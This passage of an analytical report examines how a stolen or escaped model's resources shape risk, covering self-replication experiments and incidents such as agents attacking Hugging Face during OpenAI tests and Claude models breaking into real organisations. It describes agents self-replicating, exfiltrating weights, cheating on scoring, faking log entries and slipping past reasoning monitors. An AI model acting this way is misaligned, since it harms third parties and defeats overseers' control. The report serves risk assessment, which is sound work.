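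Newer models gain more from a large budget. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, while older models gained less. On The Last Ones, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, although it could use up to 100 million tokens. Experiments that use open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 as stand-ins might therefore lead researchers to conclude that extra computing helps a thief little, even though it would greatly help someone who had stolen a better model.

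According to AISI, more computation helps most where an agent can check its own work. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, revising and resubmitting answers to Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when they were not. The hacking tests always included this feedback, which is fairly realistic because an intruder can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

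Answers in biology can seldom be checked so quickly. When Wallace and colleagues had many copies of a model answer the same biology questions and took the most common answer, the scores did not improve. Someone making a toxin may have to try the model's advice in a laboratory to learn whether it was right. For such tasks, a state with a stolen model could gain more from its laboratories than from its data centres.

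### The user's expertise

The UK institute also commissioned RAND to find out how much a hacker's own skill matters. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 people of different skill levels, half of whom had AI models to help them. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the gains in the trial were too small to be statistically significant. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

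Half of the participants with AI access encountered refusals, and 40% of that group had to ask at least three more times. A thief who had removed the model's refusals would not lose that time, so the trial may understate how much a stolen model would have helped the same people.

RAND then gave the same exercises to AI agents in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The agents were the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, which lets a model run commands on a computer. They solved every exercise, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Their instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the people supervising them did little except deal with stuck processes. On these exercises, a criminal group's lack of experts, or an escaped model's lack of any human help, would hardly have mattered. The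 models were newer than those in the trial and worked as agents instead of chatbots, so we can't tell how much each change affected the results.

Skill may still matter on harder problems. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The best teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as many tasks as comparable teams without it, whereas less skilled teams did worse with AI. The organiser, Hack The Box, did not assign teams to the two groups at random, so teams that used agents may have differed in other ways. The results may contrast with RAND's trial because an easy exercise only requires someone to start the agent, while on a hard one an expert can see when it is on the wrong track. If so, a state's specialists would add most to a stolen model on tasks that it can't quite finish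 alone.

In biology, results depend on whether the work is done on paper or in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

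Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert results. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question. No group of experts used the models, so the study can't show how much a state's biologists would gain from them.

The models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 alone, against 0.25 for novices with models and 0.33 for experts without them. A test that relies on novice users can therefore underestimate what the model could do with a more skilful user, or alone after escaping.

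Text is a poor substitute for practice in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble producing a virus from genetic material. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because people learn techniques such as keeping samples sterile more easily by watching than by reading.

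These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones might help more. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether the company's model Beam helps novices more than Kimi K3 does in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial was too small to produce statistically significant results and involved no laboratory work. Reflection has since begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

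People with partial expertise may benefit more than novices. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. It also describes AI agents that direct a two-armed robot to do routine cell culture about as well as people do by hand. A holder with such equipment would need fewer skilled workers, but of the three holders, only a state is likely to have it.

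### Resources that nobody has tested together

No study has compared how the same model performs with a state's resources, with a criminal group's, and with only those it could find for itself. Researchers have varied one or two resources at a time, usually computing power or the user's skill, and the effect of combining resources may differ from the sum of their separate effects. For example, an expert who notices that an agent is stuck could make a large token budget more useful, or make it unnecessary.

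AISI's hacking tests also use simulated networks with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A noisy attacker therefore scores as well as a quiet one, although in a real network the noisy one might be caught within minutes. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, but acknowledge that such tests would be much more complex and expensive, and that the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

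Evaluators often don't specify whose resources they are imitating. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that they describe the attacker before testing, as medical researchers register the plan of a trial. The description would cover technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An evaluator could write one description for a state and another for a criminal group, then test the same open-weight model under both. An escaped model would need a third, but Zhang's scheme covers only human attackers.

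The state's version would be by far the hardest to carry out. As Zhang notes, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that even after extensive evaluations it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

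## Experiments on self-replication and resource acquisition

An escaped model's resources are harder to imitate in a test than a thief's, because the model has to acquire them itself. Researchers usually divide that work into four parts: obtaining the weights, obtaining computers or the money to rent them, installing a working copy, and *persistence*, which means keeping the copy running and out of human control. A model that has already copied itself out has done the first part once, but it has to do the other three each time it moves or makes another copy.

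### Testing the parts separately

AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, has 20 groups of tasks that cover all four parts. In one group, the agent has to copy weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength. In others, it has to sign up for a cloud account, pass an identity check, or install copies of itself across a network so that each copy can repeat the task. The tasks use simulated cloud and payment services where possible.

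AISI tested seven models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups, but on only 9 when limited to the hardest versions. The score is lenient because it measures the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time would score about 50% (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). Allowing ten attempts is realistic for opening an account, since a rejected application has few consequences, but generous for smuggling weights out of a company, which may block further attempts once somebody notices one.

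Every model failed the identity check completely, although AISI expected newer image generators to change that. Models also struggled to set up lasting copies from scratch and to get past realistic defences around the weights. Some failures had little to do with ability, as when models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, or noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would count these failures as evidence of inability.

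In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI gave later figures for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still weak at installing copies and keeping access to them. AISI still thought real-world success unlikely, partly because a model would have to complete the steps in sequence without anybody noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of the four parts, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

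AISI intends the tests to support claims that a model cannot replicate by itself. It reasons that a model that cannot do every task probably cannot replicate, while a model that can do them all might still fail in practice. The first inference holds only if every task is necessary for replication. A model that takes over other people's computers needs no bank account, so failing an identity check would not stop it.

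### Copying on a computer the researchers provided

The first widely reported claims that models could replicate came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), the researchers told an agent to start a new running copy of itself on the machine it was already using. They ran ten trials with each of two open-weight models. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of its trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. The agents dealt with obstacles, such as missing files and conflicting programs, without help.

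The group's 2025 study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves. It contrasted this result with the findings of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested some of their own models and judged the risk of self-replication minimal.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that fairly small models could handle the installation, but the agents already had the weights, the agent software and a suitable computer. An escaped model that had all three would only have the installation left to do.

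### Taking over a computer and installing a copy

In May 2026 experiments by the security research lab Palisade Research, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to gain control of another system by hacking it, copy a model and its agent software there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered questions.

Each agent received one instruction to replicate onto a named target, then worked without human help. In most runs, the attacker and target were isolated environments on a single server. The target had one deliberate weakness, no active defences, and enough accelerator memory and disk space for the copy. The table gives results for the first target.

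| Agent | Model it copied | Success rate without refusals | Success rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |

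The number in each Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The smallest of the three models had the highest success rate, but its lead over the largest could be due to chance.

Palisade quotes rates that exclude refusals. Those are the right rates for assessing a stolen model, because a thief can train it to stop refusing. When a model spreads by itself, any copy that refuses its instructions ends its branch of the chain, but refusals are too inconsistent to reliably stop the spread. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the time on the first target, never on the second and 78% on the third.

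For the second and third targets, Palisade started from a saved copy that an agent had installed in a successful run. Qwen3.5-122B's success rate was 9% on the second target and 6% on the third. The targets had different weaknesses, so the lower rates don't show that the copies were worse than the original. An agent with these rates would complete all three steps in about one run in a thousand if it had one attempt at each target, and more often if it could keep trying.

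Palisade also ran a chain on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. It gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first machine, and 2 hours and 41 minutes later a working copy was running on the fourth. Each copy attacked the next machine by itself, although Palisade had set up every machine to direct the copy to the right address. At the 33% success rate from the main experiment, three successes in a row would happen in about one run in 27. The chain therefore shows that copies can continue the process, but not how often they would.

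Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in 2. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs and produced 29 working copies. The gains on this target came in copying and installation, which had been among the models' weak points in AISI's tests a year earlier. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade links the improvement to better hacking and better coding, but better hacking can't explain it on this target, because Opus 4 already broke in every time.

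Better agent software might raise the rates further. When an agent agreed to the task but failed after handing the copying to a second agent, it was usually because a file transfer was slow or the task record had grown too long for the model to take in. A developer that cites such failures as evidence of inability is relying on faults that somebody could probably fix without changing the model.

### Why it matters that Opus copied Qwen

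Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ran on their developers' servers throughout the experiment and had no access to their own weights. Palisade gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B to install instead. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus can install a much smaller model on a computer it has taken over, and a developer can't use it to estimate how likely an escaped Opus would be to copy itself.

The copy would also have only Qwen's abilities, so if it attacked the next machine, it would succeed at Qwen's rate of 6% to 19%. Anthropic could stop the Opus agent that began the process by closing its account, but that would not affect the copies of Qwen.

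Qwen3.6-27B fits on a single accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, which Palisade says rents for $1 to $2 an hour. The illustrative 2-trillion-parameter model needs 16 larger accelerators at $48 an hour. An agent would have to gain control of the two servers that hold them and make the servers work together, which none of these experiments required. A connection of one gigabit a second can transfer the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, about 119 gigabytes, in 16 minutes, but would take four and a half hours to transfer those of the 2-trillion-parameter model.

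In some of Palisade's runs, the agent found that Qwen's weights were publicly available and downloaded them instead of copying them from its own machine. A model with secret weights would not have that option, and if it lost its last copy, it would have to break into its developer's systems again to get another.

Palisade's public simulator estimates how fast copies might multiply if every agent had an unlimited supply of targets like those in the experiment. According to The Decoder, Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours in the simulator. Palisade calls this an upper limit. That many copies would also be physically implausible for a model as large as the illustrative one, because they would occupy 208,000 accelerators.

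### Weak targets, visible traffic and scarce hardware

Palisade's critics mostly accept its results and dispute how much they matter outside the laboratory. O'Reilly, a cybersecurity expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, noted that malware has copied itself for decades and that Palisade had deliberately planted the weaknesses. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that the agents had performed a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks.

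*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* acknowledges that real systems would have defences that its targets lacked, and that an attacker would usually need more steps to gain the same control. It argues that its main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that hacking ability is improving independently. This is a reasonable argument for the copying results, and agents have since broken into a real company's servers. But the overall success rates apply only to undefended targets.

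Critics also expect the file transfers to expose an agent, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious, as Live Science reports. Palisade answers that large model files and busy accelerators are normal wherever people work on AI, which are also the places with suitable hardware. It adds that agents used several transfer methods, and that a replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. A copy that lasted 10 days could make about 240 hour-long attempts, if it could find that many targets. But the 10-day figure covers intrusions in general, and owners of accelerators may react much sooner.

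The shortage of suitable hardware is the strongest of the three objections, and Palisade largely accepts it. Few internet-reachable servers have accelerators that could run these models. Palisade thinks the main obstacle to replication in the wild is probably finding such servers that an agent could also break into, but it did not test this. Watkins considers self-replication by a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos infeasible for now because of the resources it would need. Palisade replies that capable models are getting smaller and accelerators more common, and that an escaped model might train a smaller one to imitate it. The developer's findings about the original model would not extend to the smaller one.

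Anthropic's October 2026 experiments, which ran a model on Android TV boxes, also tested whether agents could install models on unfamiliar hardware. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B installed another small model on eight of nine kinds of hardware. In a separate test, the much larger GLM-5.2 tried to spread an 8-billion-parameter model, rather than itself, across eight machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the fifth. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the researchers had removed some of the security steps.

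Like Opus in Palisade's experiment, GLM-5.2 spread a model much smaller than itself. Even a large number of such copies may have very little computing power between them. According to 华尔街见闻, the Anthropic researchers calculated that a botnet of 2 million cheap devices could run about 133,000 copies of a 26-billion-parameter model, but that together the copies would produce only as much output as about 40 H100 accelerators. That many H100s could run two or three copies of the illustrative model, but the botnet could not run even one at a useful speed because its computing power is spread over so many slow devices.

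The study also found that copies can build up practical knowledge for themselves. When each generation passed its notes on installation problems to the next, the installation success rate rose from 45% to as much as 84%. Copies with the same weights can therefore differ in practical knowledge, and a population that survives for a while may get better at spreading without further training.

The worm built by Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto and elsewhere handles scarce hardware differently. Most of the machines it takes over cannot run a language model, so they send queries to the few that can, as the researchers explain on their group's site, CleverHans. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 467* that the worm's success rate was about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying itself to the new machine. Multiplying these rates gives about 37% for a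 complete attack. The researchers had supplied ready-made tools for the copying stage, so the 88% is not comparable with Palisade's installation results.

### Ability and inclination

All of Palisade's agents replicated because Palisade told them to. Palisade distinguishes *capability*, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from *propensity*, whether it tries, and measured only capability. A thief who wants to release a worm can likewise instruct a model to replicate. The results are therefore more relevant to that kind of misuse than to an escaped model, which would need its own reason to replicate.

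There is some evidence that models are inclined to replicate or exfiltrate themselves, mostly from situations that researchers designed to provoke this behavior. In one of the Fudan scenarios, described by BGR, the researchers set up the agent to detect an approaching shutdown and copy itself to avoid it. The Fudan group's 2025 study also reports self-exfiltration without explicit instructions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The paper also cites a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer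 cluster.

AISI, by contrast, had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by December 2025. The findings are compatible, because a model may have no general tendency to replicate but still copy itself when that helps with a particular goal. Palisade expects, mainly on theoretical grounds, that such goals will become more common as developers train models for longer tasks, since an agent that keeps running and controls more resources is more likely to finish them.

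Refusals make it difficult to measure a model's ability separately from its inclination. A developer can't use a refusal as evidence that the model is unable to do a task. A refusal is mildly reassuring if the developer is relying on the model's good behaviour, though Qwen's changing refusal rates suggest that refusals on one set of prompts don't reliably predict refusals on another.

### What the agents had to earn

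The experiments differ widely in how much of an escaped model's work they left to the agent.

| Experiment | What the researchers supplied | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's RepliBench | Simulated services, payments and people | Each step separately, including obtaining money and keeping access |
| *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* | Weights, agent software and a suitable computer | Copy the files and start the copy |
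| Palisade's experiments | Weights, a named target with suitable hardware, no defenders | Take control, then transfer and install the model |
| The Toronto worm | A model, a test network and copying tools | Find and exploit weaknesses, and use the captured computing power |
| Anthropic's eight-machine test | A small model to spread and machines with reduced security | Find the machines, install the model and continue |

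None of these agents earned real money and used it to keep itself running, and none had to get a frontier model's weights past a real developer's security. Outside RepliBench's simulations, they also had no bank accounts or human helpers. AISI thought in 2025 that models would face significant barriers in the financial system without people to help them. A criminal group already has such people, so a developer who saw a model fail an identity check would be reassured about the model escaping but not about it being stolen.

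Persistence has been tested the least. Palisade ended its longest chain after three steps, although the last copy could have continued, and nobody was trying to find or remove the copies while they spread. The experiments therefore provide no estimate of a copy's average lifespan. They also provide no realistic estimate of its earnings. These two quantities determine whether a population of copies grows.

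Given the Palisade results, the invented company with the grid test can no longer assume that an escaped model would fail to install software on a machine it controlled. Its claim would have to depend on the model's size, the scarcity of suitable hosts and how soon their owners would react, and the company has no test of the last two. AISI wants future tests to cover the whole process under realistic security, but notes that such tests are hard to build because real systems are complex.

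## Recorded incidents and the resources behind them

Real incidents involve active defenders, real payment systems and unplanned obstacles, which few of these experiments included. But an incident helps show what a new holder could do only if we know whether the weights left the developer, who set the goal, whose computers ran the model and who could stop it.

### Few known thefts, many imitations

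At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights, and about their defences against theft. Alper notes in the Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few thefts of weights by malicious actors are publicly known. The companies did not immediately comment.

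Khanna feared that a hostile non-state group with a stolen model might endanger all of humanity, whereas China might use one to wipe out America's lead in AI. Treating the group as the greater danger depends on what the thieves want, because a state has far more means to cause a catastrophe.

The best-known loss of model weights is the LLaMA leak of March 2023. About a week after Meta began sharing the model with approved researchers, somebody posted its weights on a public forum. The case is a poor guide to a secret theft from a leading developer, because the leak was immediately public and the model was weak by today's standards.

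In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee published a report on Chinese AI models. None of its five headline findings concerns stolen weights, though the report also has a classified annex. One finding is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, which usually means distillation.

Accusations of distillation are much more common than reports of theft. According to Alper, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, training their own models on the outputs of leading Western ones. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that MiniMax has also been accused, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect distillation. It also describes a bill with "AI Model Theft" in its title that covers copying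 through queries, not stolen weights.

A developer can close an imitator's accounts, but it can't withdraw a model the imitator has already trained. That model needs its own tests, and even these may not be enough. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave and how secure they are.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret string. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package server called Artifactory. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells to the public.

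On 8 July, agents found a way to make Artifactory fetch pages from the internet. They also began leaving messages for each other in its folder names. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their credentials and then run the agents' commands. Within 13 hours of first running code on one server, the agents had administrator access to several groups of machines. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over five days.

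Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating on behalf of METR. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had set the original tasks, but no human told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they hoped to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Agents also set goals for each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

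The agents acted on Hugging Face's servers, but the models behind them kept running on OpenAI's computers. A small program on the captured servers checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and sent back the results. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents also used accounts on four other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data.

OpenAI supplied the agents with a lot of computing. Some could use far more reasoning tokens than OpenAI's products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board. The agents pooled the computing that OpenAI had given to separate runs by sharing their discoveries. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. Others that had nearly used up their budgets risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

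OpenAI has not published those budgets, but Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of model access just to analyse the records. At $3 per accelerator-hour, that sum would rent the hardware for one copy of the illustrative 2-trillion-parameter model for more than 11 months. A model that had just escaped could not pay for an operation on this scale.

The end of the attack also suggests how much the agents depended on OpenAI. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but think an outside process probably ended the runs. Activity on the board had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Agents running from their own copies of the weights on other machines could have carried on.

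The attack may have needed much less computing than it used. Individual agents made several crucial discoveries, while others duplicated or obstructed each other's work. But Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that a single agent could not have reached alone, even if it had run for a very long time. Nobody has published a repeat of the attack with ten agents or with one, so developers can't use the attack to work out how many copies an escaped model would need.

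Neither investigation reports that any weights left OpenAI, but METR's did not cover the extent of the security breach, and OpenAI's technical report does not appear to rule out that weights were taken. On 19 July, agents gained full control of a research cluster and obtained access tokens for the service that stores OpenAI's cloud secrets. OpenAI later moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. The size of the weights would have made a transfer harder to hide. The illustrative model is about 2,700 times as large as one private file that the agents took, which was 731 megabytes.

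OpenAI could stop the model because it controlled the hardware, but doing so still took several days. It had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, then found another version still in use, which it shut down on 29 July.

The agents did resemble stolen copies in one respect, because they ran without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI had turned these off to measure the models' full ability. It later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tests can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual agent software and instructions. A thief who copied only the weights would not get that protection.

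### Claude's break-ins during tests

Nine days after OpenAI's first public statement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, from January 2026. In each case, an outside partner had built a hacking exercise and mistakenly left it connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude it had no internet access.

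These agents worked alone for 10 to 34 hours and pursued only the assigned exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

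Claude Mythos 5 went furthest in trying to find resources for itself. It set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to do this, and it needed a phone number to register the address. It tried and failed to pay for a number with cryptocurrency and with credentials for online payment services. It then found a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

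This is a rare observation of a model looking for money outside a simulation, and it supports the view that models have trouble getting money. But the lack of money did not stop the attack. An evaluator who assumed that the model had to pay for a phone number would have wrongly concluded that it could not publish the package.

The work also took little computing. If one copy of the illustrative model had done it on 16 rented accelerators, 10 to 34 hours would have cost between $480 and about $1,630. A small criminal group could afford that, and an escaped model might do that much computing on its first host before the owner noticed. The Claude incidents are therefore better evidence than the Hugging Face attack of what a holder with little computing power could do. They are not evidence that a model could operate independently, because Claude did not have to find a computer to run on, pay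 for it or hide from its owner.

A fifth case came from AISI's testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. According to Alper, Meta and Google have reported similar behaviour by their agents. Anthropic's accounts do not report any weights leaving.

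### Attackers who do not need to steal weights

People who want an AI model for hacking can often use one through its developer's service. Smith (2025) reports that attackers used Claude in what Anthropic, which thwarted the attack, called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI. Anthropic attributed the attack to a Chinese state-backed group, so even a group that might be able to steal a model's weights may need only an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

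In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were using cheap open-weight models and illicitly resold access to other models. Resold access gives an attacker a stronger model without requiring accelerators, but only until the developer identifies which customer is reselling it. An attacker with an open-weight model has to find hardware but can keep the model indefinitely. Defenders can use open-weight models too. According to Schneier, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to decipher most of the agents' encrypted commands.

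A criminal group that steals weights gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one it can already get. AISI's July comparison put that gap at four to seven months in hacking. This is a weak motive for a difficult theft, which may partly explain why so few thefts by criminals have come to light. The gap also limits what a developer can learn from past criminal attacks. Attacks with open-weight models show roughly the least that a group could do with a stolen frontier model, and attacks through accounts show what people can do while the developer is still monitoring them.

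The table compares the cases. "None reported" means that the published accounts mention no loss of weights.

| Case | Did weights leave? | Who set the goal? | Whose computers ran the model? | Who could stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Yes | Anyone who downloaded it | The downloaders' | Nobody could recall the copies |
| Distillation campaigns | No; the imitator trained new weights | The imitator | The developer's for the original, the imitator's for the new model | The developer could block queries but not the new model |
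| Hugging Face attack | None reported | OpenAI set the tasks; agents chose the target | OpenAI's | OpenAI; Hugging Face could only shut agents out |
| Anthropic's four incidents | None reported | Those who set the exercises; Claude chose or misread the targets | Presumably Anthropic's | Anthropic and its testing partner |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | None reported | AISI set the task | Presumably Anthropic's | AISI and Anthropic |
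| Attacks through Claude accounts | No | The attackers | Anthropic's service | Anthropic |
| Crime with resold access | No | The criminals | The developer's | The developer, once it found the account |
| Crime with open-weight models | Already public | The criminals | Their own, rented or hijacked machines | Hosts or police could stop a copy, but nobody could withdraw the model |

The LLaMA leak is the only one of these cases known to have given a developer's secret weights to a new holder. The escapes show how agents behave while a developer pays for their computing and keeps them running. None of these agents had to keep operating without that support, as a self-exfiltrated model would.

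### Slow detection and missing evidence

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and an internal team noticed signs of it around then. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The agents got out again on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the attack on Hugging Face came 11 days later. On 16 July, before that alert, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own models four days after the disclosure.

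Anthropic took longer. It found the January incident in August, after a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Better monitoring could shorten such delays. OpenAI calculates that its current system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But Anthropic found that its new monitors of this type would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they relied on the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

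Copying weights can take much less time. At one gigabit a second, somebody could send out the illustrative model more than 50 times in 11 days. Tighter security might slow or expose such a transfer, but a developer can't assume that it would notice a theft in time to prevent it, or even to warn anyone before the thief starts using the model.

Searching the records afterwards may not show whether a model's weights were copied out. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes they noticed were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. This seems to conflict with the finding by Wijk and colleagues, unless OpenAI means different logs. Network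 records kept on a separate system would be better evidence of whether a large file had been sent out.

How much the lack of known thefts should reassure anyone depends on who the thief would be. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% estimate that a state has stolen a frontier model, and thinks such a theft would have had a 10% chance of becoming public by now. Hearing of none lowers the estimate only to about 18%:

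0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18.

If the thieves were activists who would publish the weights, the theft might have a 90% chance of becoming public. The same starting estimate then falls to about 2%. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two thieves is realistic, because few of the major state attacks known to RAND's experts have become public. A company that discovers a theft may also prefer not to announce it. The attempted thefts that Khanna asked about could be more informative than the few known successes, because a company may have detected many attempts even if it has never detected a successful one.

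The absence of reported escapes should be somewhat better evidence against a large population of escaped models, since the copies would have to keep finding hardware and money, and each search could expose them. It is weaker evidence against a single quiet copy, because even when the January agent broke into real organisations from a test that Anthropic had commissioned, the company did not know until August.

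## What company policies and laws assume about the holder

When a developer discovers late that somebody has taken its model's weights, it at first has only the results of earlier tests, which may not have accounted for the new holder's resources. Whether anyone runs new tests depends largely on what the company has promised and what the law requires.

### Anthropic's 2025 policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks that is no longer in force, gave unusually clear instructions for taking theft into account. It set *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which the company had to strengthen its safeguards. Two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons differed in who was using the model.

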